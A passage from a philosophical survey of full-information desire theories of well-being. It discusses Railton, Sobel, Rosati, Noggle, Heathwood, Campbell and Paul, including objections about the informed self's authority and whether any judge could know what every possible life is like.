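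A more modest version has the informed self assume only that the man knows about its wish. If he trusts his informed self, he could naturally come to share the wish. Shemmer thinks this version is better but still rejects it, because the informed self has no standard for deciding what to wish for.

The only version he finds coherent adds such a standard. The informed self may want something for the man only if it would be rational for the man to adopt that desire once he learned of it, which requires a justification that he or someone he could trust would understand. This works well in some cases. If the glass contained petrol, somebody could show the man the evidence, and he already wants to stay alive.

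However, the justification has to start from something the man already wants or has reason to want. Suppose he has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his informed self has tasted vanilla and prefers it. According to Shemmer, tasting vanilla caused that preference but did not justify it, so the informed self cannot give him a reason to choose vanilla. Even if it claimed that vanilla would give him a kind of delight he already wanted, nobody could check that the two delights felt the same. The informed self's tastes may also keep changing over its life, so its advice must rest on something more stable.

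In another case, a man in the mood for an action film sees the latest James Bond. It is good of its kind, but watching it makes him want something subtler, and he has a terrible time. He would have had a great time at a drama if he had wanted to see one. Intuitively, seeing the drama would have been better for him, but no information he could have had beforehand would have required him to want it. Shemmer concludes that we must either give up defining well-being by informed desires or revise our intuitions. If we revise them, a person's good depends on his current desires and on those he has good reason to acquire, given his stable desires and publicly available information.

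Revising our intuitions would be a serious loss for full-information theories, which seemed attractive partly because they could count things like the untasted pineapple as good for a person. The vanilla ice cream is a similar case. Shemmer considers the reply that the man would have preferred vanilla if he had tasted both, and answers that a preference someone does not have cannot constitute his good. A full-information theorist could object to this step, since full-information theories hold that a preference he would have had can constitute his good. Shemmer needs an independent argument against that view. Even if full-information theorists are right about this, they still have to say how the informed self should adjust its wishes to someone with different goals.

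### Better off dead

The informed self might even want the actual self to die. Sobel raised this worry in a 1994 article, which the post by crazy88 summarises. The informed self has known far richer lives than the actual self will lead (in one model Sobel considers, by living them in turn with bouts of amnesia). It may see the actual self as we might see ourselves after an accident that caused severe mental damage, and conclude that someone so limited would be better off dead. This may sometimes be true. But the informed self might conclude it only because the actual life is so much worse than the others, even if that life is well worth living.

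This contrast between relative and absolute loss suggests a reply. A concert pianist who loses a finger has lost a great deal, but her life may still be worth living. If the informed self concludes that a life is worse than nothing because it is far worse than its own, it has reasoned badly, which the formula already rules out.

The reply works if informed wishes are only evidence of what is good for someone, because the informed self could then misjudge how good the actual life is. The reply is harder to defend on the constitutive use, where the actual life is good or bad only because of what the informed self wants for it, so there is no absolute level to misjudge. An informed self that understood every fact and still wanted the actual self to die might have made no mistake by the theory's standards. The theory could require the informed self to value the actual life fairly, but this would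 require a prior account of how good that life is.

The LessWrong writer gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, dismisses the worry as an obvious anthropomorphism, because it attributes a human reaction to an ideal judge. This reply may work for some kinds of ideal judge, but Railton's A+ is a human who starts with A's psychology. Some people in A+'s position might pity or despise their former selves, and others might be fond of them.

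### The problem of scope

Even a sympathetic informed self would want some things that do not contribute to the actual self's good, like the soldier who would die for his comrades. Railton accepts that an informed and rational person, imagining himself in his actual self's place, might want to seek other people's well-being as an end in itself.

In *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, Sobel asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to your career. You could know all the facts and choose the forest without thinking that this choice is better for you. Sobel calls an account of well-being inclusive if it counts all of a person's preferences and exclusive if it leaves some out.

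Inclusive accounts seem to make self-sacrifice impossible. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, discusses a well-known case from the philosopher Mark Overvold. A father wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college, but his only large asset is a life insurance policy. He kills himself and makes it look like an accident, and his sons go on to have happy and rewarding lives. Heathwood adds that the father knew when he chose that, if he lived, he would get over his guilt about the college and have a long and satisfying life. He plainly sacrificed his own good. But he was fully informed and preferred the shorter life, so an inclusive theory that ranks lives by informed preference implies that the shorter life was better for him. Railton's formula does not help, since the father's informed self might want him to make the same choice.

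Inclusive accounts raise a further problem for utilitarians who add up people's welfare, because they can leave people with less for caring about fairness. In an example Sobel takes from Allan Gibbard, Iago wants a whole cake for himself, while Desdemona wants to divide it equally because that would be fair. A compromise halfway between their preferences gives Iago three quarters. If Desdemona is a utilitarian who accepts an inclusive account, she will now consider that division fair and prefer it. The next compromise leaves her with an eighth, and her share keeps shrinking towards nothing.

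One response is to leave out moral preferences. This would remove Desdemona's concern for fairness, but people also have non-moral preferences that are not about their own good. Someone who identifies with a nation, a team or a university department can want its success more than he benefits from it. David Sobel imagines coming to want to maximise the welfare of everyone named David, and says that this desire would be neither moral nor directly connected with his own well-being. Brandt instead limits the theory to "self-interested" preferences, but he would have to explain that term without relying on the idea of a person's interests. According to Sobel, James Griffin's account of which preferences count is explicitly circular.

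Overvold offers a more exact test. He counts a desire only if the outcome could not logically obtain unless the person existed at the time. The desire for the rain forest to survive fails, since the forest could survive without her. The desire for her husband to be happy seems to pass, because she could not have a husband if she did not exist. Overvold therefore adds that she must want the outcome because it essentially involves her. Her desire for her husband's happiness then doesn't count, but a desire to be there to see it or to cause it does. The test also excludes the father's desire for his sons to go to college, so the longer life can count as better for him.

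However, Overvold's test includes some desires that seem to have little to do with a person's good. Sobel points out that keeping my promises and not killing anyone essentially involve me, yet people usually treat these as moral limits, not as benefits to themselves. The test also excludes too much. Heathwood thinks that if a fan's greatest desire tonight is for her team to win, no theory of welfare can deny that a win makes things go well for her in at least one respect.

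Heathwood suggests that a theory can count every desire if it ranks lives differently. It would compare the desires the father would have within each life, giving more weight to stronger ones, and rank higher the life with the greater balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, whichever whole life he prefers. The longer life could easily rank higher, in which case choosing the shorter one is a real sacrifice. A full-information theorist can apply the same method to the desires the father would have if informed. But then his informed preference between the two lives has no special authority, and A+'s overall verdict as an adviser no longer settles what is best.

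Adding up desires causes trouble in other cases. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) discusses Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor painful. Each morning the addict wakes with a very strong desire for an injection and satisfies it at once from a plentiful supply. His life contains many more satisfied desires than before, but he seems no better off. Parfit suggests counting only what people want for their lives as a whole, or for large parts of them. This avoids counting the addict as better off, but it brings back the problem of the father, who prefers the shorter life as a whole.

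Heathwood now proposes to count only desires in which a person is genuinely attracted to something, not those in which she is merely disposed to try to get it. Suppose you and a good friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you pretend to be full so that your friend will eat it. All evening you go on preferring that your friend had it, so even a theory that adds up all your desires seems to imply that you did what was best for you. But if you gave up the slice because it was the right thing to do, and not because giving it up attracted you, Heathwood can say that eating it would have been better for you. He thinks the same distinction solves the addict problem.

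Heathwood rejects idealisation, so he does not combine this proposal with full information, but a full-information theorist could count only what the informed self would find genuinely attractive. The main problem is that the boundary between the two senses of "desire" is unclear. Heathwood does not claim to have defined them strictly, and some people are strongly attracted to their ideals. If an informed person longed for the rain forest to survive as keenly as you craved the pizza, the theory would count the forest's survival as good for her, even if she never saw it or heard what became of it.

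## Testing whether the informed self still speaks for you

Even if a theorist has worked out which of the informed self's wishes bear on the actual person's good, the actual person could still ask why she should care what that self wants for her. The philosopher Mark Johnston, in a passage quoted in Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, imagines hearing that an ideal observer's evaluation differs from his own. He thinks he could answer "So what?" without contempt for reason or value. Rosati argues that this answer can be reasonable.

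### Rosati's argument

Rosati starts from the resonance requirement, which says that a person's good must be something she could care about. An ideal-advisor theory gives people two things to care about: the thing itself and the fact that their informed selves want it for them. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller who craves milk, finds clear fluids unappealing, but this alone does not show that they are bad for him. According to Rosati, though, learning that he would want them for himself if he were informed should matter to him somewhat. She calls this two-tier internalism, which requires that a person would care about the thing under ideal conditions and that what she would care about under those conditions matters to her as she is.

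Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a person's good is whatever her informed self wants for her, then the fact that this self wants something must be able to matter to her as she actually is.
2. To appreciate all her options fully, her informed self needs emotional capacities and character traits that she may lack.
3. With these capacities and traits, the informed self will care about things that she does not, and will want some things for her as a result.
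4. She may therefore learn what her informed self wants for her and remain unmoved, without making any mistake.
5. So her informed self's wishes do not always settle what is good for her.

For this argument, Rosati supposes that someone could be fully informed about very different lives, though she later denies it. The conclusion is only "not always", but a full-information theory covers everyone, so one person who was rightly unmoved would be a counterexample.

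Murphy compares the argument with a well-known objection to Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asks which principles people would agree to in an imaginary situation, and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin questioned whether such an agreement could bind real people. Real agreements bind people because they consented, and real people have not consented to an imaginary agreement. The comparison is imperfect because full-information theorists claim that the informed self's wishes determine the woman's good, not that she has agreed to anything or must obey that self. Rosati's objection is that the woman should not be indifferent to her own good.

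### The blunt woman

An example from Norlin (1995), a review of Rosati's paper, makes her argument easier to assess. A woman freely points out her friends' faults and failures. She may know that her remarks hurt them, but she lacks empathy and does not know what the hurt is like. Her informed self has to empathize with the friends to find out. It will then probably mind their discomfort and want her to be gentler, but she doesn't care when she hears this. Norlin compares her to a woman who hates chocolate, who need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

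The comparison makes the case look easier than it is. The chocolate-obsessed self has an extra taste but learns nothing new about the actual woman from it. Railton's idealised self, A+, would know that she hated chocolate and would presumably want her to order something else. But empathy is how the blunt woman's informed self learns something true about her life, namely how her remarks affect the people around her.

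Whether she can reasonably shrug also depends on why her informed self wants her to be gentler. It might want this for her friends' sake, but that wish, like wanting the rain forest to survive, need not concern her own good. Or it might foresee that her friends will stop calling and she will be lonely. But then she already wants company, and any frank acquaintance could tell her the same thing. Rosati needs a case in which the informed self fully appreciates a life of sympathetic attention to others, finds it richer than the blunt woman's, and wants it for her for that reason. Someone without empathy could understand this explanation and still see nothing in that life for herself.

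A defender might reply that she could learn empathy, and that the resonance requirement concerns what a person *could* care about. This would save the theory, but the requirement would then rule out very little, because people can come to care about almost anything with enough training or a dramatic enough experience.

### A conversion that the facts did not require

The blunt woman's informed self needs its new trait to know something. Shemmer gives an example in which the change isn't needed for knowledge. A man's informed self undergoes a religious conversion that its information permits but does not require, and then wants him to convert too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the man to convert, even if he learned that his informed self wanted him to.

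A defender of the blunt woman's informed self can say that it knows more than she does and that its wishes reflect this knowledge. This defence fails for the convert, because another version of the man could have learned exactly the same facts and remained an atheist. The facts alone therefore do not explain the wish. The theory could count only wishes that all equally informed versions of a person would share. This would prevent accidents from determining a person's good, but it would leave many important choices without an answer, probably including whether to live a religious life.

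The conversion case also relies on fewer assumptions than Rosati's argument. Shemmer assumes only that the informed self's advice must be reasonable and open to justification, so someone who rejects the resonance requirement would still have to answer the case.

### Another person, another character, or no authority

When someone protests that her informed self is "not really her", as Rosati puts it, she could mean that it is a numerically different person, as her sister is, or that it is the same person with a different character. She could also mean that its verdicts have no authority for her, whoever it is. People often confuse these claims, but Rosati's argument depends only on the one about authority.

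Noggle shows why numerical identity does not settle the matter. He imagines events that turn him into a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi. The neo-Nazi would have his body and his past, and on many theories would be the same person. But Noggle would be extremely distressed to learn that he would become this man, and he could not identify with the man's concerns. Being the same person is therefore not enough for authority. It may not be necessary either, since people reasonably take advice from doctors and friends. (A defender could object that a doctor only provides evidence about a patient's good, while the informed self is supposed to determine it.)

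A change of character does not always remove the informed self's authority. Noggle says that he might be too shy to enjoy being a stand-up comedian and too impatient to appreciate being a parent. A shy man might well be delighted to learn that he would love performing once he lost his shyness, especially if he had always wished he were less shy. Changing into the neo-Nazi is different because the neo-Nazi's concerns are radically opposed to Noggle's own. Noggle says that such a change destroys a person's *integrity*, meaning the concerns, commitments and other attitudes that make her who she is psychologically.

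Rosati concedes that the informed self need not be strictly identical to the original person. In her view, we can give authority to the informed self's reactions if its standpoint "speaks to those concerns that led us to seek" such a standpoint. Defenders of full-information theories therefore don't have to show that a person would survive an enormous increase in knowledge, but they do have to show that her informed self would still serve the concerns that gave her a reason to consult it. Rosati doubts that we can be sure of this, because becoming fully informed would change someone's personality so much that it might introduce traits whose influence on her good we should reject.

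Norlin treats whether ordinary people would care about their informed selves' wishes as an empirical question. A survey could show how many people would care, but not whether those who didn't care were making a mistake, which is what the argument depends on.

### Do people already defer to better-informed selves?

One reply is that people give authority to their better-informed selves every day. In an example from Loeb, someone wants to see a man hanged, but would lose that desire if he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused. It would be absurd for him to complain that the new attitude belonged to somebody else.

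This reply works well for small corrections. But Loeb's spectator presumably wants the whole time to see the accused man hanged, and he learns only that he has picked out the wrong man. His better-informed self shares his original concern, so the case meets Rosati's condition. It does not show that a person should defer to a self with different concerns.

Acquired tastes are a harder case for Rosati. Noggle points out that someone may have no desire to go to the opera, even though he believes friends who tell him it would enrich his life. He may need experience or education before he can enjoy it. People who have acquired a taste this way often say that the thing was valuable all along, and that only their own limitations kept them from seeing this. Someone who takes a music appreciation course is, in effect, trusting a future self with different tastes.

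Approval after a change is weak evidence that the new self speaks for the old one. Shemmer's convert presumably approves of his conversion, and the man in Sidgwick's example who sinks into the life of a contented pig never regrets it. People who sign up for a music course usually want to broaden their tastes before they start, and that earlier wish is a better reason to trust the later self than the later self's satisfaction is.

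A defender could also say that the objection takes the informed self too literally. On this view, the informed self is only a vivid way of describing a set of corrected desires, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is really you. Noggle answers that you would still have these desires only if you had other traits, experiences and beliefs. He suspects that philosophers overlook this because they think of desires as if they were like beliefs. Ideal conditions for finding the truth can remove everything peculiar to one person's point of view, since what is true for you is also true for me, but what makes your life go well may not make mine go well.

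### Ideals a person already has

Rosati also argues that full-information theories cannot properly address the question of what kind of person to be. In her view, these theories identify a person with her current motives, but she may have ideals that conflict with those motives. The blunt woman, for instance, might enjoy making cutting remarks and still wish she were kinder. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that personal ideals are part of a person's motivational system, so a full-information theory can take them into account.

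This is a good reply when the person already has the ideal. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, an informed self with empathy is closer to the person she wants to be, so she has an obvious reason to take its advice. But she may be content with her bluntness. Noggle admits that people might change their deepest concerns on learning what an ideal version of them would want. He regards this as more a decision about which person to be than about what is good for the person one is now.

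Beaulieu also argues that the changes a person undergoes in becoming fully informed are beneficial. If "beneficial" means that they improve her understanding, the blunt woman can agree and still ask why the improved self's new concerns should count for her. If it means that they are good for her, the reply relies on the idea of a person's good, which the theory is meant to define.

### Is the resonance requirement true?

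The resonance requirement itself may be the premise most open to attack. Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, calls Rosati's case for it the most comprehensive available, but argues that none of her five arguments succeeds. He agrees with her that the best way to state the idea is two-tier internalism, but argues that two-tier internalism is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it.

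If Sarch is right that two-tier internalism excludes every theory of well-being, its conflict with full-information theories does not count against them in particular. We would have more reason to reject two-tier internalism than to conclude that nothing is good for anyone. But rejecting it would deprive full-information theorists of one of their main reasons for starting from desire.

The dispute is hard to settle by intuition. Hawkins reports that the philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that the requirement's intuitive appeal is not enough reason to accept it, because many intuitions also count against it. She thinks he overstates the point, since people who find the requirement compelling rarely find the supposed counterexamples compelling too. But she sees little prospect of the two sides agreeing.

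Hawkins's own version of the requirement would block Rosati's argument, because it applies only to goods a person already has. The blunt woman would have to respond positively to a more sympathetic life once she was living it, but she doesn't have to be drawn to it now. Hawkins accepts that someone's best choice may be one she does not recognise as good at all, particularly if its benefits would come only after she had changed greatly. Johnston's "So what?" would then be no evidence about whether the change would be good for him.

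However, this requirement doesn't show that the informed self has any authority. The neo-Nazi and the convert may both respond very positively to their new lives. Hawkins claims only that a positive response is necessary for something to be good for a person, so she isn't committed to saying that these lives are good for them. A full-information theorist who adopts her requirement still has to explain why the informed self's wishes settle what is good for a person.

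### How much change, and who decides

Some of the problem would go away if becoming informed changed the person less. According to Norlin, Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that define full information as everything there is to know about a person's options. He thought she might accept a theory that required only what the person is capable of knowing. She also refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of distress and aware of the available information. But Rosati later wrote that we have "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject any desire theory of welfare.

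Noggle would keep the idealisation but limit it to changes that preserve a person's deepest concerns. He describes a person's beliefs and desires as a web, with the convictions around which she organises her life near the centre. A desire can count towards her good if she could have it without losing these concerns. This limit allows an informed self who knows more than she does, and probably one who is less shy, but it excludes the neo-Nazi.

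Two cases from Shemmer show the drawback of this limit. In one, a man hates gay people, and the hatred reflects his deepest emotions and most central desires. His informed self spends two weeks stuck on an island with a gay man, comes to respect gay people, and wants his actual self to change completely. The actual man can only conclude that his informed self has been bewitched or has lost its mind. Shemmer thinks readers will still agree with the informed self that the man would be much better off if he changed. In the other case, a gay man's informed self has come to feel disgust at homosexuality and wants him to begin changing his desires. Few readers would think this change was good for him.

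Both informed selves have had new experiences, and both actual men reject their advice. The amount of change is also similar, so it cannot explain why the cases seem so different. If each actual man decides which changes to accept, the first can veto the loss of his hatred. If the informed selves decide, the second informed self will approve of its own disgust. A theorist could instead ask which change is an improvement, but she would then need a prior view about what is good for people.

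Noggle in effect judges whether the informed self speaks for a person by her deepest concerns, not by her opinion when she hears the advice. This is probably the best answer for someone who wants to keep the resonance requirement, and it fits Rosati's condition that the informed self must speak to the concerns that led us to consult it. But it implies that the first man would not be better off without his hatred unless something else he cares about just as deeply, such as friendship or honesty, gives him a reason to lose it. If the blunt woman cares about understanding her friends, her informed self can tell her something she wants to know, and its advice has authority for her. If she doesn't, and her bluntness is central to who she is, the theory implies that a gentler life would not be better for her, even if she would love it once she had changed.

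## Supplying the information: can anyone know what every possible life is like?

In her argument about the blunt woman, Rosati assumed that an informed self could learn what every life open to a person is like, but it is not obvious that anyone could.

Suppose Clara is thirty and has to choose between entering a convent and having a family. She could find out the convent's timetable, how many novices leave, how little the parents of newborns sleep, and how satisfied nuns and mothers of her temperament say they are at sixty. She might still have no idea what it is like to pray in silence every morning for thirty years, or to love a child of her own. She lacks *experiential knowledge*, which means knowing what something is like from having lived it, as opposed to knowing facts about it.

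Full-information theorists since Mill have asked for something of this kind. Railton's formula, which Shemmer quotes, requires the person to be "fully and vividly informed" about himself and his circumstances. The formula specifies what the informed self must have, but not how the self could get it.

### Sobel's three models

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that no way of getting it succeeds, and calls the whole approach "unworkable". In the summary by crazy88, his argument rests on two claims. One is that people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them. The other is that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. A theorist who accepts both has to decide whether the informed self, acting as judge, lives the lives it compares, and whether it remembers the earlier ones while living the later ones:

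- If the judge does not live the lives, it has to learn about them from descriptions. This is the report model.
- If it lives them one after another and remembers them as it goes, it follows the serial model.
- If it forgets each life before the next begins and recovers all the memories at the end, it follows the amnesia model.

On the report model, Clara's judge receives a complete description of the convent and of family life. A thought experiment by Frank Jackson suggests why this may not be enough. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision, yet she seems to learn something when she first sees red. Experience could still be physical. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, allows that knowing what a life is like may just be having physical information in a special form. Sobel's objection requires only that reading a description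 does not put the information into that form.

If Clara has looked after her nephews and spent a few weeks alone in the mountains, she can use those experiences to imagine a little of what motherhood and the convent would be like. Since Sobel's first claim covers only some lives, the report model may be good enough for choices between lives close to ones a person already knows. But a theory of welfare also has to cover the choices that would take a person furthest from anything she has known.

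The serial model gives the judge first-hand experience, but of the wrong lives. Campbell imagines that the year 1963 falls within every life the judge has to live, and that President Kennedy is assassinated in many of them. The news can shock the judge only once. In every later life, it will react differently from the person whose life it is supposed to be sampling. In Clara's case, a judge who has already raised her children will enter the convent missing them. A nun who never had children would feel nothing of the kind, so the judge has not found out what Clara's life as a nun would be like. Living the convent first does not help, because the judge then brings thirty years of prayer to family life. (Whether the order of the information should matter at all is a separate choice for the theorist.)

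The amnesia model removes this interference. While living as a nun, the judge doesn't remember the children it had in other lives, so it can't miss them. Campbell compares this to a dream that the dreamer takes for reality while it lasts and remembers vividly on waking, along with the rest of her past. But the judge's other memories later return, and according to crazy88, Sobel argues that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, because the judge now evaluates it from a different standpoint. As a nun, Clara's judge was calm in the chapel because it felt that God was listening. Once it also remembers several lifetimes as an atheist, it may recall the calm but no longer believe that God was listening.

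Sobel also suspects that the process might drive the judge mad. It would wake up remembering a vast number of lives, with different spouses, convictions and deaths, and it is hard to see why anyone should take its advice. Requiring the judge to be sane may not help, because perhaps anyone similar enough to Clara to set the standard for her good would go mad under these conditions, and then she would have no judge.

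A theorist could avoid both problems by giving each life to a separate judge and letting the judges vote and bargain. In a post, crazy88 discusses a scheme like this, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and points out that no judge has lived all the lives, so each may overvalue or undervalue parts of their own. This problem, crazy88 concludes, might be fatal to a theory of what a person's good *is*, but not necessarily to a method of estimating it.

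### Rosati's judge without a character

Rosati reaches a similar conclusion by asking what sort of person the judge would be. She asks how we can compare the loves and hates we would have "as the different persons we would become" if we chose a secular or a religious life, or the arts or business. Choosing an ice cream is much easier because, as Norlin explains her point, eating licorice rather than peach does not change someone's tastes, so she can try both flavours and judge them by the same tastes. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness" is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle.

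Her argument can be set out in five steps:

1. To appreciate a life fully, a judge needs the traits that make it appealing to the person living it.
2. Some lives require traits that exclude each other, such as sympathy and obtuseness.
3. A judge able to appreciate all of a person's possible lives must therefore be able to take on any of these traits and drop them again.
4. Such a judge has no settled character of its own.
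5. Without a character, it has no basis for preferring one life to another.

Murphy compares this kind of objection to Michael Sandel's criticism that the people who choose principles of justice in Rawls's imaginary situation are too "unencumbered" by the contexts that make decisions possible. He quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations a full-information theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, Clara may treasure her oldest friendship partly because she has only one life in which to have such a friend. A judge that has experienced thousands of lives may find it hard to see what is special about that friendship.

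Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown such a judge to be impossible. In his view, she can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. The fourth step does look too quick, since an actor can play a saint and a murderer in the same week without losing his own personality. Likewise, on the amnesia model, the judge could have a nun's traits while living as a nun and its own traits when comparing lives. Beaulieu similarly defends full-information theories against Rosati, arguing that a good enough memory would let the informed self appreciate viewpoints it does not share.

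But the judge must have some traits when it makes the comparison, and these will affect how it sees what it remembers. Campbell adapts a case from Rosati in which the judge is obtuse. It understands other people while it is living a sympathetic life, but becomes obtuse again whenever it wakes up. Campbell thinks that experiencing so many other perspectives would make the judge less obtuse. He adds that what a person notices at a dinner with friends depends largely on her traits at the time. If the judge lived through the dinner as that person, it would notice what she noticed, and an ideal memory would preserve it.

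His point about the dinner explains how the judge could remember everything that mattered to someone, but not why the judge would still care about it. A man who has lost his faith may remember every detail of his first communion and feel nothing. And if living all those lives does make the judge less obtuse, the judge's final character comes from the procedure, not from the person whose good is in question. Rosati's argument seems strongest here, because a judge who keeps Clara's character will only partly appreciate some of her possible lives, while one who comes to appreciate them all equally may no longer have her character.

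### Choosing to become someone else

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies the same difficulty from the standpoint of the person choosing. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes them deeply, including what they most want. Tasting a new fruit can be epistemically transformative without being personally transformative. Having a first child, one of Paul's main examples, is often both.

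Suppose Clara gives up the idea of the convent and asks only whether to have a child. Under standard decision theory, she should give each possible outcome a value, multiply it by the outcome's probability and add up the results for each option. On a scale from 0 to 100, she gives 60 to staying childless, a life she knows well. She thinks that if she has a child, she has an 80 per cent chance of taking to motherhood and a 20 per cent chance of struggling. She gives struggling a value of 30, though this is little more than a guess. If taking to motherhood is worth 75, having a child has an expected value of 66, and she should have one. If it is worth 65, the expected value is 58, and she should not. The decision therefore depends on how good taking to motherhood would be for her, and she cannot put a value on that because she does not know what it is like to love her own child.

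Other parents can tell Clara how they reacted, but Paul doubts that this is enough for her to know how *she* would react. A critic could answer that a large survey of women very similar to Clara would give her a reasonable estimate. Paul suggests that Clara instead ask whether she wants to discover what this new life is like and who she would become.

For a full-information theory, Clara's ignorance is only a practical problem, but the change in her preferences is more serious. Suppose the judge knows exactly what both lives are like. Using the preferences Clara would have as a mother, it scores motherhood at 90 and childlessness at 40. Using the preferences she would have if she stayed childless, it scores motherhood at 50 and childlessness at 70. Neither set of scores contains a factual mistake, so more information will not decide between them.

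The theorist could follow Sidgwick, who asked what a person would *now* desire, and say that Clara's present preferences count. But Clara has not yet loved a child, and a judge who has vividly experienced loving one may no longer have those preferences.

### Information that depends on the date

Requiring the judge to know less might make its task easier. Brandt required only the information available to the science of the person's time. Loeb objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on the date.

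Two smokers, one in 1920 and one in 1970, have the same constitution and temperament, and both enjoy smoking for its own sake. In 1920 nobody has established that cigarettes cause lung cancer, so the first smoker's desire could survive Brandt's procedure. The second smoker's desire might not, because he would have to picture the cancer repeatedly and vividly. A theory that tied welfare to this procedure would then imply that smoking was good for the first man but not for the second, even though it did the same damage to both. It would also imply that scientists changed what was good for smokers when they established the link, though it is more natural to say that they discovered something about it.

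Brandt could reply that his procedure tests whether a desire is rational, and that no one could fairly have accused the smoker in 1920 of ignoring facts that nobody knew. This reasonably defends his use of "rational". But if the theory is about what is good for the smoker, it has to count the undiscovered facts, because he can be badly off without being at fault.

Limiting the judge to present science also does little for Clara. It removes many facts about chemistry and disease, which a powerful mind could presumably learn from a book, but it doesn't solve the problem of experience. Nuns have known for centuries what convent life is like, yet no scientific discovery has enabled them to pass that knowledge on to someone who has not lived it.

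### Could the facts be enough?

Other philosophers reject Sobel's first claim, that people must experience some lives to evaluate them. Anton Tupa, in a 2006 dissertation defending a desire theory of welfare, argues that a judge could assess a life perfectly well from factual knowledge, without taking up the viewpoint of the person living it. He finds it hard to see how knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense.

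This seems right about many cases. You can know that you would rather not be tortured without having experienced it. A man who has never tasted pineapple could learn from a perfect brain scan that he would enjoy it more than any fruit he has eaten, which would give him a good reason to try it. The judge does not need to taste the pineapple either, as long as it knows how the man would respond.

However, these facts move the judge only because it already cares about pain and enjoyment. Much of what a nun values in her life may be her relationship with God. Clara's judge could know that, as a nun, she would find this relationship more important than anything else, and exactly how strongly she would feel about it. If the judge cares only about enjoyment, it will count the contentment the relationship would bring her and ignore the relationship itself, which is what she would think mattered.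 If the judge does care about a relationship with God, we can ask why, since the facts about Clara's future feelings did not require it to. Tupa's reply therefore works less well when a new life would give someone new things to want than when it would give her more of what she already wants.

### Comparing lives two at a time

Campbell accepts that the judge must live the lives, and defends a version of the amnesia model. He uses it to measure what he calls phenomenal well-being, how well a life goes for someone from the inside. The judge enters each life with no memory of any other, and afterwards remembers accurately how every moment felt at the time. It then compares the lives in pairs, revisiting them as often as it likes, and says which life in each pair was more satisfying.

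The more satisfying life in each pair gets two points and the other gets none. If the judge cannot confidently tell which is more satisfying, it calls them roughly equal and gives each one point. Campbell needs the points because rough equality is not transitive. Suppose the judge cannot separate life X from life Y, or Y from Z, but can tell that X is more satisfying than Z. X then gets three points, Y two and Z one, which ranks all three lives. He expects the result to be accurate but not perfectly precise.

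This procedure gives Campbell good answers to several objections. Loeb worried that going through lives repeatedly would make a judge bored, bitter or indifferent, but a judge with amnesia lives each one as if for the first time. Campbell concedes to Rosati that nobody can fully appreciate a sadist's pleasures and a philanthropist's at the same moment. But people can say whether they prefer chocolate or strawberry ice cream, even though they can't fully appreciate both at the same moment.

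Campbell also needs all experiences to lie on one scale of satisfaction, and his argument for this is weaker. Someone might think it impossible to compare playing catch with her son to eating a good Thai meal. Campbell tells her to imagine a hair in the dish, then a rude waiter and too much spice, until the game of catch is clearly better. This shows that she can rank the two when the difference is large enough, but not that the game and the original meal were nearly equal. Even when two things are only loosely comparable, one is still clearly better once the other becomes bad enough.

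The larger problem is that a full-information theorist cannot easily borrow Campbell's solution. Campbell asks the judge which life *felt* more satisfying, not which it wants. He hopes that most people whose most satisfying life would be that of a serial killer would not want that life for their actual selves, even if they knew this. He suggests that even a laboratory rat might be able to make the comparison by pressing levers. He thinks there is already a fact about how satisfying each life is, so the judge only detects it, which is the evidential use of an informed judge. The constitutive use needs the judge's preferences, which a ranking by satisfaction does not provide.

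Campbell mentions that his ranking could serve as the first stage of a fuller theory, which would then mark down lives that were satisfying but immoral or inauthentic. The theory would still need to say what determines how much to mark them down. If the judge's preferences do, the theory faces the same questions about the judge's character and memories as before, and if something else does, desire no longer determines the final ranking.

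### How good does the judge have to be?

Sobel's critics can also say that he asks too much. His objections apply to a judge that must never make a mistake about any life, and perhaps no theory could meet that standard. For any non-trivial question about what computer programs compute, no general procedure can answer correctly for every program (a result in computer science called Rice's theorem). If lives could be as varied as programs, no procedure could correctly evaluate all of them. But utilitarianism faces the same problem, because the consequences of an action might depend on a program whose behaviour nobody can predict, and people do not usually reject utilitarianism for this reason.

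The comparison helps someone who uses informed preferences as evidence of a person's good, since an economist or a doctor can accept a method that is sometimes wrong. It helps the constitutive theorist less, because she holds that the judge's verdict determines what is good. She can call that verdict mistaken only if she can describe a better judge whose verdict would be correct.

She might describe a series of judges, each better informed than the last, and say that Clara's good is whatever their verdicts converge on. The judges would probably agree quickly that a happy family life is better for Clara than thirty years in prison, but they might never agree about the convent. The theory would then not answer one of the questions Clara most wanted answered.

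Another complaint is that Sobel and Loeb treat an ideal judge too much like an ordinary person. Boredom, forgetting and going mad are weaknesses of human minds, and a mind that could remember ten thousand lives and stay calm seems physically possible. This is a fair answer to the objection about boredom, and to the one about madness if the judge's mind need not work like Clara's. But a stronger mind would still face the problem of the nun's faith. It would remember being certain that God was listening and being certain that nobody was, and a larger memory would not help it decide which attitude to bring to the comparison.

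Each power added to the judge also makes it less like Clara, and this matters more the more the lives differ. If she were choosing between two convents of the same order, a judge could live in both with the same faith and compare them without becoming a very different person. To compare life in either convent with raising a family, it has to decide how much of the nun's outlook and how much of the mother's to keep.

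## Fixing the order, form and moment of the information

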